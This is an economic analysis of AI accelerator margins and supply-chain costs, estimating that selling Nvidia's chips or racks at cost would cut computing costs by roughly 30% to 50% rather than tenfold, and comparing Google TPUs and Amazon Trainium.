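In January, TSMC set a capital budget of $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026, and it has since raised the upper limit to $64 billion, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC has record profit of NT$ 763 billion in the 3rd quarter* (2026). If TSMC reaches the top of its fourth-quarter forecast, its 2026 revenue will be about $177 billion. At an operating margin of 58%, its costs would be about $74 billion.

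With the same costs and a 25% margin, TSMC would have revenue of $99 billion and an operating profit of $25 billion. Depreciation reduces profit without using up cash, so that cash can also go towards new factories. Assuming depreciation is another $25 billion, TSMC would have $50 billion before tax, $14 billion less than it is investing. At its actual margins it has about $128 billion, twice what it is investing. To finance the whole programme from its own earnings, it would need a margin of about 35%, or somewhat more after allowing for tax.

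For the B200, raising TSMC's margin from 25% to 35% would add only about $200, so the floor would be $4,800 instead of $4,600. TSMC could also borrow the missing money or sell shares, if investors expected the new factories to earn a decent return. A foundry that had stopped growing would need to invest much less.

SK hynix is also earning more than it plans to spend on factories. Nam reports that the company intends to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, which is more than its operating profit for the third quarter. That money won't fund SK hynix's own factories, though high profits can still encourage construction by persuading a company that its next plant will be profitable.

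### Are high margins a reward or a rent?

Nvidia may need its margin to cover research, software and risk, or the margin may come from market power and a shortage of chips. If Nvidia needs the margin, a price close to manufacturing cost would save buyers money for a few years but leave them with worse chips afterwards. If the margin comes from market power or scarcity, it could shrink a lot without making later chips worse.

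Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, says in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Jensen Huang* that the company worked on CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its chips for general computing, for 20 years and lost money for most of that time. He says Nvidia also assigns large numbers of engineers to AI labs, where their tuning often doubles the speed of a lab's software. Doubling a lab's utilisation of its chips saves it as much as halving their price. Huang has an obvious interest in this account, but if he is even roughly right, some of Nvidia's margin pays for research and engineering support that estimates of parts leave out.

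Huang also recalls that about 60 companies were making 3D graphics chips when Nvidia started, and that only Nvidia survived. An investor who had bought a share of every one would need Nvidia's profits to make up for the failures, so a survivor's margin looks excessive if you ignore the companies that lost. But past failures can justify only a limited amount of profit. If each of the 60 companies had lost $100 million in the mid-1990s, the $6 billion total would have grown to about $105 billion by now at a 10% annual return, and Nvidia earns that much in about four months.

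Nvidia also takes risks on future demand. Patel puts its purchase commitments to foundries, memory makers and packaging firms at almost $100 billion, and cites a SemiAnalysis report that they will reach $250 billion. If demand collapsed, Nvidia could have to pay for parts it couldn't use, as happened on a small scale with the H20. A loss of the whole $250 billion would equal about ten months of its operating income at the October rate.

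The same commitments can protect Nvidia from competition, because a rival with a good design cannot ship it without memory and packaging. Patel suggests that this is Nvidia's real advantage. Huang agrees that few others could make such commitments, but says suppliers invest for Nvidia because they know it can sell their output, which is compatible with Patel's view.

Patel also questions whether software explains the margin. About 60% of Nvidia's revenue comes from five large cloud companies, which have the engineers to write software for other chips. Huang replies that most of the chips these companies buy are for outside customers, who want Nvidia, and that no other system offers as much performance for its total cost. He adds that outside firms that help design custom chips themselves earn margins of about 65%. If Nvidia's chips are that much better, buyers have a good reason to pay more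 for them. But a chip's value to its buyer is different from its development cost, and competition from an equally good chip could lower the price a lot while still leaving Nvidia enough to pay for its research.

Nvidia needs only a small part of its margin to fund its present research. In the July quarter it made $9 of operating profit for every dollar it spent on research, and it could have doubled its research budget and still had an operating margin of 59%. In the October quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses. Even generous allowances for past losses and future risk seem to leave most of the margin unexplained.

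It is harder to tell how much of the remainder comes from scarcity. Huang acknowledges that Nvidia's chips are in short supply, but says the company never raises prices in response to higher demand and never sells to the highest bidder. He says it fills orders roughly in the order they arrive, except when a customer's data centre isn't ready. If that's right, Nvidia charges less than some buyers would pay, and part of the profit from scarcity goes to cloud companies that get chips early and rent them out.

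Nvidia's gross margin rose only from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year to October 2026, while its revenue doubled. That fits Huang's description, but prices can still change when the margin is stable. If a part costs Nvidia a dollar more, it has to raise the chip's price by four dollars to keep a 75% margin.

Micron's results are much clearer evidence of scarcity rent. In the quarter to August 2026, its revenue was 379% higher than a year earlier, but its total costs, including research, rose only 37%, from $7.7 billion to $10.5 billion. If costs grew in line with output, Micron was charging about three and a half times as much for the same amount of memory as a year earlier. Spending on research or new factories can't explain such a large increase, so most of it has to be scarcity rent.

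Memory makers can reply that they need good years to make up for bad ones. The industry has gone through repeated booms and gluts, and a company that earned only 25% at the top of a boom might not survive the next collapse. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted, supply-limited business* (Hsiao, 2026) argues that this pattern is weakening for now. SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. If those customers must buy the memory even if demand falls, they carry part of the risk that boom-time margins used to cover.

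## How far would compute prices fall if chips sold at cost?

Writers on AI forums have argued that computing would be about ten times cheaper if chips sold at cost. One estimated that the silicon in an Nvidia accelerator costs about $2,000, while the accelerator sells for $25,000. Another cited reports of 80% to 90% margins on the H100 and concluded that, without scarcity, a dollar would buy about ten times as much computing. The tenfold estimate isn't very far off for the chip alone. The $2,000 figure excludes memory and packaging, but even with every part included, a B200 sells for about five and a half times what it costs to make.

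But nobody can train a model on loose chips. They sit in servers, joined by a network, in a building with its own power supply and cooling, and a lower chip price makes none of those cheaper. Let s be the accelerators' share of the total cost of computing, and let m again be their gross margin. If sellers give up the whole margin, then

new total / old total = 1 − s × m

If chips make up 44% of the total cost of computing (s) and selling them at cost cuts their price by 80% (m), the total falls by about 35%. A tenfold fall requires s × m to reach 0.9, so even making chips free would achieve this only if they made up at least 90% of the original total.

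The exact margin affects the fall in total cost much less than it affects the markup. Raising m from 80% to 90% doubles the markup, but with s at 44%, selling chips at cost would cut the total cost by 40% instead of 35%. The tenfold claim is wrong mainly because it treats s as 100%.

### The chip's share in older clusters

Accelerators made up an average of 44% of the hardware and energy cost of training leading models up to the end of 2023, according to *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The rest of the server made up 29%, the network between servers 17%, and energy 9%.

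The researchers estimated how much the rest of a server adds to the cost of its chips by comparing the price of Nvidia's own eight-chip servers with the price of eight separate chips. The server cost 1.54 times as much as its chips for the P100, 1.69 times for the V100 and 1.66 times for the A100. For other chips they used an average of 1.64, and they added 23% to the price of each server for networking. On those figures, a server with $10,000 of chips costs $16,400, or $20,200 with networking, so accelerators account for about half of the hardware cost.

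Three comparisons, all with chips older than the H100, are weak evidence. The breakdown also leaves out buildings, data-centre staff and maintenance, so the accelerators' share of the full cost was lower than 44%. But Nvidia sold those servers itself, and the 29% for the rest of the server includes its markup. If the 80% margin applied to the whole server, selling it at cost would cut the total by 58%.

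### A campus of 100,000 H100s

In a reference design for 1,024 H100s, the servers cost about $33,800 per chip and the network costs $8,200 per chip. Connecting 100,000 chips into one system requires more switches, which add perhaps $2,000 per chip. If land, buildings, cooling and power cost $500 million for the campus, they add another $5,000 per chip. The total is then about $49,000 per chip, or $4.9 billion for the campus.

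If 90% of the server's price is margin, removing all of it would save $30,400 per chip, or 62% of the total, and make computing 2.6 times cheaper. That is about the largest reduction possible based on these figures.

A 90% margin is probably too high for the whole server, which also contains conventional processors, ordinary memory, power supplies and a case. Cottier and colleagues estimate that an H100 system costs $8,665 per chip to manufacture, which implies a margin of 74% on a price of $33,800. The $500 million for buildings and power systems looks too low. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, and Epoch AI estimates that a typical data centre costs $14 billion per gigawatt of server power, excluding computing equipment. At that rate, the buildings and power systems cost about $18,000 per chip instead of $5,000. With both changes, the campus costs $62,000 per chip,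 and selling the servers at cost saves $25,100, or 40%.

### Racks and data centres in 2026

Nvidia's current racks hold 72 accelerators, 36 conventional processors and the switches that connect them. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated what the largest cloud companies pay for two models, the GB300 and its successor, Vera Rubin. The breakdown below comes from *VR200 Vera Rubin NVL72 機櫃 BOM 全拆解與 ODM 供應鏈格局* (2026), stock-llm-wiki's summary of the bank's figures.

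| Part | GB300 rack | Share | Vera Rubin rack | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72 accelerators | $2.52m | 63% | $3.96m | 51% |
| Memory outside the accelerators | $0.37m | 9% | $2.00m | 26% |
| Assembler's charge | $0.11m | 3% | $0.15m | 2% |
| Everything else | $0.99m | 25% | $1.69m | 22% |
| Total | $3.99m | 100% | $7.80m | 100% |

The GB300 rack costs $55,500 per accelerator and the Vera Rubin rack $108,400. The accelerators account for a smaller share of the newer rack's cost, even though Nvidia plans to charge $55,000 for each one, up from $35,000. Ordinary memory has become expensive, and the new rack holds 54 terabytes of it for its conventional processors, three times as much as the GB200 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*.

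Smaller customers pay more. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) draws on recent purchase orders for GB300 racks at just under $5.0 million, of which the accelerators account for about $3.4 million, or 68%. The figures are slightly altered to hide the buyer, but they come from actual transactions, so they are better evidence than a bank's model, though only for small orders.

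Each accelerator in the GB300 rack probably costs about $9,500 to make. That is a third more than a B200 costs to make, plus about $1,000 for this year's rise in memory prices. At a price of $35,000, the margin is 73%. Accelerators account for 63% of the rack's price, so selling them at cost would reduce that price by 46%.

Including the data centre around the rack lowers the accelerators' share of the cost again. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports the brokerage Bernstein's estimate that a gigawatt of GB200 racks costs about $35 billion, including the building. Accelerators were 39% of that, networking about 13%, and mechanical and electrical systems close to a third. Bernstein also put Nvidia's gross profit at about 29% of the total, which matches a 70% margin on the accelerators and conventional processors together. This is nearly a direct estimate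 of s × m, so a data centre would cost about 29% less to build if Nvidia sold those chips at cost.

Bernstein applied the same reasoning to a smaller cut. If the margin fell from 70% to 50%, chip prices would fall by 40%, and the same money would buy nearly 19% more racks.

By June 2026, Bernstein's estimate for Vera Rubin had reached $47.3 billion per gigawatt, made up of $32.3 billion for the racks and about $15 billion for the building and its equipment. Bernstein put the price of one rack at $9.1 million, well above Morgan Stanley's figure, according to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Bernstein's figure is higher mainly because it expects the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to rise from $16.60 per gigabyte to about $53 by 2027, when Nvidia ships the racks in volume, and expects Nvidia to pass the increase on.

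Bernstein therefore counts HBM separately from the accelerators. With HBM included, the accelerators cost $5.05 million per rack, or 38% of the cost of the data centre.

| Cost per megawatt | GB200 data centre | Vera Rubin data centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerators, including HBM | $13.7m | $18.0m |
| Everything else | $21.3m | $29.3m |
| Total | $35.0m | $47.3m |
| Accelerators' share | 39% | 38% |

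So s has hardly changed between the two generations, although a megawatt of data centre now costs a third more. At a 75% margin, selling the accelerators at cost would save about 28% or 29% in both generations.

### Cost per chip-hour

The up-front bill gives too much weight to buildings, because they last far longer than chips. Total cost of ownership corrects for this by spreading the cost of each asset over its lifetime. It covers everything an owner pays per hour of chip use, including hardware, financing, buildings, power and upkeep.

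SemiAnalysis has put this cost at $1.41 an hour for an H200, which is an H100 with more memory. The capital cost of the hardware accounts for $1.06, and running and housing the chip accounts for the other $0.35. Even if all the hardware were free, including servers and network, an hour would still cost $0.35, a quarter of the original. The cost of using this chip therefore could not fall tenfold without cheaper electricity or data-centre space.

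If the accelerator is half of the capital cost, as in the clusters Cottier and colleagues studied, cutting its price by 80% saves $0.42. The total falls by 30% to $0.99, and running costs rise from 25% to 35% of the total.

SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* gives more recent totals. It lists the largest cloud companies' hourly costs as $1.22 for an H200, $1.86 for each accelerator in a GB200 rack and $2.31 for each accelerator in a GB300 rack. It doesn't break these totals down, but the parts of the GB300 figure can be estimated from other sources.

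The owner pays $92,100 up front for each installed GB300 accelerator. At Morgan Stanley's prices, the accelerator itself costs $35,000 and its share of the rest of the rack costs $20,500. Data Gravity puts the cost of an installed rack at $5.68 million, about $680,000 more than the rack itself, so installation and network connections add $9,400 per accelerator. Each accelerator's share of the rack's 140 kilowatts is about 1.94 kilowatts, which requires $27,200 of buildings, power systems and cooling at $14 billion per gigawatt. The accelerator accounts for 38% of the total, almost the same share as in Bernstein's estimates.

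In a model of a one-gigawatt data centre by Epoch AI, the annual charge for repayment and financing is 24% of the purchase price for servers and networks and 13% for buildings. For the accelerator,

$35,000 × 0.24 / 8,760 hours = $0.96 per hour

Electricity in the same model costs $0.13 per chip-hour, at a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14%.

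| Per chip-hour, GB300 | Today | Share | With the accelerator at cost | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerator | $0.96 | 41% | $0.26 | 16% |
| Rest of the rack | $0.56 | 24% | $0.56 | 35% |
| Installation and network | $0.26 | 11% | $0.26 | 16% |
| Buildings, power systems, cooling | $0.40 | 17% | $0.40 | 25% |
| Electricity | $0.13 | 6% | $0.13 | 8% |
| Total | $2.31 | | $1.61 | |

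The total matches SemiAnalysis' figure to the cent, though partly by luck, because the table leaves out maintenance, staff and taxes. For the GB200, Epoch AI's model gives an annual cost of $8.5 million per megawatt, or about $1.78 per chip-hour for a 132-kilowatt rack, which is close to SemiAnalysis' $1.86.

Selling the accelerator at cost lowers the total hourly cost by 30%. The share spent on buildings and electricity rises from 23% to 33%, and the accelerator then costs less than half as much as the rest of the rack.

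Reasonable changes to the inputs don't alter this much. With electricity at 15 cents, the fall is 29%. If the computing equipment lasts only three years, the fall is 33%, because hardware makes up more of the hourly cost. If it lasts seven years, the fall is 28%. The price of the accelerator matters more. A small buyer who pays $47,000 for each one, as in Data Gravity's purchase orders, would see a fall of 38%.

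A stronger objection is that the 1 − s × m test assumes owners would keep building the same system. If accelerators became cheap while electricity and buildings stayed expensive, owners might save money by buying more accelerators and running each one more slowly, which usually takes less energy per operation. Cost per FLOP would then fall somewhat further. This saving is limited because every extra accelerator needs a place in a rack, which at $20,500 costs twice as much as the accelerator would.

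### Margins on everything else

The test also assumes that only the accelerators are sold above cost, but Nvidia sells other parts of the rack too. Data Gravity estimates that Nvidia's products make up over 92% of a GB300 rack's value, including its conventional processors, switches and network cards as well as the accelerators. Power supplies, cooling, cabling, steel and assembly make up the rest. The assembler's charge is under 3%, so removing the assembler's margin would lower the price very little.

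GF Securities, a Chinese broker, estimated that the parts for a Vera Rubin rack cost about $2.1 million, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026). That is 27% of Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million price, which implies a rough margin of 73% on the whole rack. Cottier and colleagues' manufacturing estimate for the H100 gave a similar margin, 74%, and both are close to the 74.8% that Nvidia reports for the company as a whole.

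The broker's estimate deserves some caution, because memory accounts for only about $600,000 of the $2.1 million, while Morgan Stanley estimates that buyers pay $2.0 million for memory. Either Nvidia charges more than three times what it pays for memory, or the two lists cover different parts. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia marks up the memory it resells. Cloud companies could avoid that markup by buying the modules themselves. Morgan Stanley estimates that this would lower the price of a rack from $7.8 million to about $6.7 million, as reported in Wallstreetcn's *Not Just Memory, Nearly All Components Are Seeing Price Hikes* (2026). The buyer would still pay for the modules separately, so only part of the $1.1 million difference is a saving.

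If a whole GB300 rack sold for 27% of its present price, the rack would cost $0.41 per chip-hour instead of $1.52. The total would fall 48%, from $2.31 to $1.20.

Margins further up the supply chain add much less. Bernstein estimates that foundries, memory makers and chip-equipment makers each receive only 3% to 4% of the cost of a GB200 data centre. If all three halved their prices and every later seller passed on exactly the dollars saved, the data centre would be about 5% cheaper. Their share is growing as memory prices rise.

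The prices of networking and power equipment must also include some margin. There is no good public estimate of how much, so the last row of the table below uses assumed cost reductions of 50% for the network and 20% for the building and its equipment.

| What sells at cost | Cost per GB300 chip-hour | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $2.31 | – |
| Accelerators, but Nvidia still recovers research and overheads of $2,800 each | $1.69 | 27% |
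| Accelerators | $1.61 | 30% |
| The whole rack | $1.20 | 48% |
| The whole rack, with a cheaper network and building | $0.99 | 57% |

These are all costs to a company that owns its chips. A developer who rents also pays the cloud company's margin, which varies widely. In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, tells Dwarkesh that computing usually sells for $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year. The $2.31 in the table is equivalent to $10.4 million on the same basis, so many contracts seem to leave the owner a modest profit. But Patel says that SpaceX, which had built capacity before finding customers, was able to charge $25 million to $40 million.

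Nvidia's margin on the accelerators is only about $3.1 million per megawatt per year. At SpaceX's rates, passing all of it on to the customer would lower the rent by 8% to 13%. A developer renting at those rates would save far more if the cloud company's profit fell to an ordinary level.

An owner's computing costs would plausibly fall by 30% to 50%, depending on whether only the accelerators or the whole rack sold at cost. A dollar would then buy 1.4 to 1.9 times as much computing as it does now. The forum writers' tenfold fall would require a total cost of $0.23 per chip-hour, but electricity and buildings alone cost more than twice that.

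## What do companies with their own chips pay?

Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres, so they get much of their computing without paying Nvidia's margin. Their costs are the closest thing to a test of whether selling Nvidia's hardware at cost would make computing 30% to 50% cheaper.

In August 2026, Epoch AI compared chips by performance per dollar. It measures performance as a chip's peak operations per second times the number of bits in each number, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. An H100 does about 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, or 1.58 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. At its 2025 price of $26,000, that is 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar, which Epoch AI sets to 1. On this scale, Nvidia's GB200 scores 1.76 and its GB300 2.33, while Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.38 and Google's TPU v6e 5.88.

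The GB300's score of 2.33 seems to depend on 4-bit arithmetic. At a price of about $43,000, that score corresponds to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at 4-bit precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, the GB300 is no faster than the GB200 and would score about 1.5.

A bigger problem is that the comparison mixes two kinds of price. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay Nvidia, but TPUs and Trainium at what Google and Amazon pay to have them made, which is less than an outside customer would pay. The table below also scores three of the chips at their manufacturing cost, using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges. The scores for the TPU v7, Google's 2025 chip, assume a peak speed about 8% below the GB200's.

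| Chip | Price to its owner | Score at that price | Manufacturing cost | Score at manufacturing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB200 | $37,000 | 1.76 | $6,400 | 10 |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 5.88 | $1,750 | 14 |
| TPU v7 | $12,000 | 5.0 | $5,050 | 12 |

The TPU v6e provides 3.3 times as much compute per dollar as the GB200 at the prices their owners pay, but only about 1.35 times as much at manufacturing cost. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the difference in markups. The v6e's advantage at manufacturing cost is partly a result of its having less memory. It has two memory stacks, compared with five on an H100, and Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, call it painful for novices to use.

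### Partners, memory and software

Google designs the architecture of a TPU. Broadcom, an American chip company, works out the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at about 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%. The evidence is indirect. The investment bank UBS estimated 55%, and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, firmly rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50%.

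Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that such partners earn a 65% margin and Nvidia earns 70%. At those margins, a custom chip would be only 14% cheaper than an Nvidia chip that costs the same to make. But a GB200 sells for 5.8 times its manufacturing cost, which is a margin of 83%. At a 60% margin, the same chip would be 57% cheaper.

Amazon leaves its partners less to earn. Its subsidiary Annapurna Labs does the initial design of Trainium3, and Alchip, a Taiwanese firm, does the physical design. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that Annapurna buys the components for most of the chips itself, so Alchip has less revenue on which to earn a margin. It adds that another partner, Marvell, took far too long on Trainium2 and that Alchip had to help fix a problem with part of the chip's packaging. Amazon pays about $4,000 for each Trainium2.

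Both companies still pay the memory makers' margins. Annual spending on chip components by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose by about $30 billion between 2024 and 2025, and memory accounted for around $20 billion of the increase, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A TPU v7 has 192 gigabytes of HBM, the same as a B200. At 2025 prices, this memory costs about $2,900, more than half of the TPU's manufacturing cost. If Broadcom earns its 60% margin on the memory too, Google pays about $7,200 for it.

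The cost per useful FLOP also depends on software. Amazon claims that Trainium3 can reach 43% utilisation on conventional models with the standard PyTorch software, but only 20% to 30% on mixture-of-experts models. With code written by hand for the chip, it claims about 60% on conventional models and over 40% on mixture-of-experts models. A customer without programmers who can write that code could therefore pay up to twice as much per useful FLOP.

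The cost of those programmers per chip depends on how many chips the developer has. A team of 100 engineers at $500,000 each costs $50 million a year, which is 0.5% of the purchase price for a developer with $10 billion of chips. For a developer with $50 million of chips, the team's first year costs as much as the hardware.

### From cheaper chips to cheaper computing

Patel, Xie and Nishball estimated that running a TPU v7 costs Google about 44% less per hour than running a GB200, including the rest of the system. Later SemiAnalysis figures, $1.03 an hour for the TPU and $1.86 for the GB200, give almost the same gap. If a whole GB300 rack sold for 27% of its price, a chip-hour would cost an estimated 48% less. Google's saving is close to that even though it pays Broadcom's margin, partly because its racks are simpler and its network needs fewer switches.

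The TPU v7 offers nearly three times as many peak operations as a GB200 per dollar spent on the chip, but only about 1.6 times as many per dollar once the other costs are included. This supports the estimate that removing Nvidia's margin would cut the cost of computing by less than half.

For training, the comparison also depends on utilisation:

relative cost per useful FLOP = relative hourly cost / (relative peak speed × relative utilisation)

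Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic rents the TPU v7 from Google for $1.60 an hour, 41% less than the total hourly cost of a GB300. They assume that Anthropic can reach 40% utilisation on TPUs, compared with 30% on Nvidia's chips. The TPU's cost per FLOP used, relative to the GB300's, is then 0.59 / (0.92 × 40/30) = 0.48, a saving of 52%.

Much of that saving comes from the assumed difference in utilisation. If both chips run at 30% utilisation, the saving falls to 36%. The GB200 is also a better benchmark for 16-bit training, since it matches the GB300's speed at a lower cost. Anthropic saves 24% compared with a GB200 at equal utilisation.

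TPUs may reach higher utilisation than Blackwell chips, which achieved only 70-odd percent of their advertised peak in tests designed to maximise throughput. Google had less reason to inflate the peak figures for TPUs because it built them mainly for itself. The 40% is a judgement about what Anthropic's engineers can achieve rather than a measurement from a training run. At 19% utilisation, the TPU would cost as much per useful FLOP as a GB300 at 30%.

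Huang had complained that Google would not enter TPUs in SemiAnalysis' public benchmark. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports the first outside results for the TPU v7. The tests measured the chip running a finished model, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, in 8-bit arithmetic. The costs below are for a large company that buys its own TPUs.

| Speed for each user | TPU v7 | B200 | B300 |
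| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tokens a second: cost per million tokens | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| 20 tokens a second: tokens a second per chip | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| 20 tokens a second: tokens per dollar, with the B200 at 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The B300 costs more than the B200 but was hardly any faster at the slower setting, so the B200 is the more useful comparison. At that setting, TPU users also waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.75 seconds on the B200.

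Nvidia still leads in other settings. The TPU v7 has no native 4-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia's chips are cheaper for customers who can accept the slight loss of quality that 4-bit arithmetic causes. Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks can also assign some chips to processing prompts and others to generating answers. Google does this internally, but its software for outside customers was not yet fully optimised for it. With that method, the GB300 delivered about 30% more performance per dollar than the TPU at medium response times. Amazon's Trainium2 lags Nvidia's systems in many ways, but SemiAnalysis considers its memory bandwidth per dollar well suited to Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's score counts only arithmetic, so it doesn't reflect this advantage.

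### Does the saving reach customers?

Google rents out TPUs and now sells them too. Patel and colleagues describe an agreement under which Anthropic gets a million TPU v7s. Anthropic buys 400,000 of them in finished racks from Broadcom for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip including its share of the rack. By comparison, a GB200 rack costs $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. Anthropic rents the other 600,000 from Google for an estimated $42 billion, or $70,000 per chip, which is equivalent to five years at $1.60 an hour.

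These estimates also imply that using a TPU instead of a GB200 saves roughly $1.00 an hour, of which Anthropic gets 68 cents and Google keeps 32 cents. If the $1.60 an hour Anthropic pays is 30% below the cost of a GB200, the GB200 costs about $2.28. Google's own cost is 44% below the GB200's, or about $1.28.

The benchmark results imply a similar split for companies that buy TPUs. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts the TPU v7's lead over the B200 at 76.7% on Google's costs and 50.4% on an outside buyer's. Since Google's cost is $1.03 an hour, the buyer's must be about $1.21, and the B200's about $1.73. The buyer gets about three-quarters of the 70-cent difference between Google's cost and the B200's.

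Smaller customers probably benefit much less than Anthropic from Google's low chip costs. Patel and colleagues think Anthropic's price is at the low end of what Google charges, because Anthropic orders in huge volumes and helps Google improve its chips and software. The list price of a TPU v6e is $2.70 an hour, though major customers pay far less. At the list price, nine weeks of continuous rental would cover the $4,100 that Google paid for the chip, but not the server, building or electricity.

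Google's claims suggest that its own chips bring large profits as well as large savings. *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year* (Liu, 2026) reports that, according to Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, servers with these chips pay for themselves in under a year, half the time Google's AI servers take overall. At $1.60 an hour, a TPU v7 brings in $14,000 a year, barely more than the chip alone costs. To recover the whole investment in a year, Google must charge other customers considerably more or count income from its own AI services.

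Kurian also puts the TPU's price-performance advantage at 2.7 times for training and 80% for running models, according to *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026). The 80% figure is close to the benchmark's result at Google's internal cost but well above its 50% result for an outside buyer.

Amazon likewise shares the saving with its customers. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders that Trainium2 had about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, which would mean customers pay about 23% less for the same work. Jassy also expects that, at scale, Trainium will save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and raise its operating margin by several percentage points compared with running models on other companies' chips. If so, Amazon keeps a substantial part of the saving.

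The capital saving is plausible. Amazon had deployed about 1.4 million Trainium2s by early 2026, roughly equivalent to 930,000 H100s. The Trainium2s cost $5.6 billion, while the H100s would have cost $24 billion at $26,000 each. GB200s with the same total peak performance would have cost about $14 billion, which reduces the saving by more than half.

Jassy says Trainium3's price-performance is 30% to 40% better than Trainium2's. Combined with Trainium2's 30% advantage over the GPUs Amazon compared it with, this makes Trainium3 1.7 to 1.8 times as good as those GPUs. Nvidia's price-performance improved about as much from the H100 to the GB200, so if those GPUs were H100s, Jassy's figures don't show that Trainium3 is cheaper to use than Blackwell.

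Customers cannot yet buy as many TPUs as they want. Google first recorded revenue from selling the hardware in the second quarter of 2026 and expects most of the growth in 2027, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *Google 開始銷售 TPU 晶片，正式跨足半導體供應商行列* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company allocates computing capacity first to its own frontier AI research, then to products such as Search and YouTube, and then to cloud customers. A shortage of packaging at TSMC has reduced expected TPU output for 2026 from about 4 million to 3 million. With supply this tight, Google can sell everything it makes at somewhat less than Nvidia's prices, so it has little reason to price TPUs close to cost.

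### How many chips pay for a design?

A company that designs its own chip saves money on each one but has to pay for the design, which procurement prices leave out. The number of chips needed to recover that cost is

break-even volume = design cost / saving per chip

A TPU v7 does 92% as many operations per second as a GB200, so the same performance from Nvidia would cost 92% of the GB200's $37,000, or $34,000. Google pays Broadcom $12,000 per chip, saving $22,000. Google does not publish its design costs, so the table uses three assumed values for a full generation, including software and the masks used to print the chip.

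| Design cost | Break-even volume with a GB200 at $37,000 | If Nvidia halved the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 45,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
| $3 billion | 136,000 chips | 600,000 chips |
| $10 billion | 455,000 chips | 2 million chips |

Google makes about 3 million TPUs a year, so $1 billion of design work adds only about $330 to each chip. Even a $10 billion design would pay off comfortably at today's prices. For a developer that needed 20,000 chips, the same $1 billion would add $50,000 to each, and the developer would do better to buy from Nvidia.

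The calculation assumes that the design succeeds and arrives on time. Huang points out that companies have cancelled many custom chips. If half of all designs fail, each successful design has to cover the costs of two, which doubles the break-even volume. A chip that arrives a year late also has to compete with chips that are about a third cheaper for the same performance, because the average performance per dollar of AI chips has been growing by about 49% a year. The TPU v7 became generally available about a year after Blackwell.

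Google could also try to save Broadcom's margin, about $7,000 on each TPU v7. If replacing Broadcom cost an extra $1 billion per generation, Google would recover that after about 143,000 chips, less than three weeks' output at the 2026 rate. Marvell's trouble with Trainium2 suggests why Google might hesitate, since delaying millions of chips by a few months could cost more than the margin.

The saving also depends on a price that Nvidia sets. If Nvidia charged $13,000 for a GB200, Google would save nothing by buying a TPU v7 from Broadcom, and Nvidia would still earn a 51% gross margin on the GB200.

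## Will prices move towards cost, and can they fall below it?

Nvidia could match the price of a TPU and still make a profit, but it has little reason to while customers buy every chip it can supply. Chips go to the most valuable uses when nobody can quickly make more of them, and the price settles at what the last buyer to get one is willing to pay. When chipmakers can expand production, they add supply for as long as the price exceeds the full cost of another chip, and competition pushes the price down towards that cost.

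### A small market with a shortage and a glut

Suppose that owning and running an accelerator costs $2 an hour over its life. Some uses are worth more than others, so the rent falls as the number of chips grows:

rent per hour = $6 − $1 × (chips in service, in millions)

With 2 million chips, the rent is $4. If owners charged $3, customers would want 3 million chips, and those who missed out would offer more.

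| Situation | Chips in service | Rent per hour | Owner's profit per hour after full cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortage | 2 million | $4 | $2 |
| Supply catches up | 4 million | $2 | $0 |
| Supply overshoots | 5 million | $1 | –$1 |
| Better AI makes every use worth $2 more | 5 million | $3 | $1 |
| Supply catches up again | 6 million | $2 | $0 |

If Nvidia cut its prices during the shortage, so that owning a chip cost $1.40 an hour instead of $2, the rent would stay at $4 because the same customers would still be bidding for only 2 million chips. The cloud companies would keep the 60 cents saved. Customers would benefit only once the lower price led to more chips. The rent would eventually settle at $1.40, with 4.6 million chips in service.

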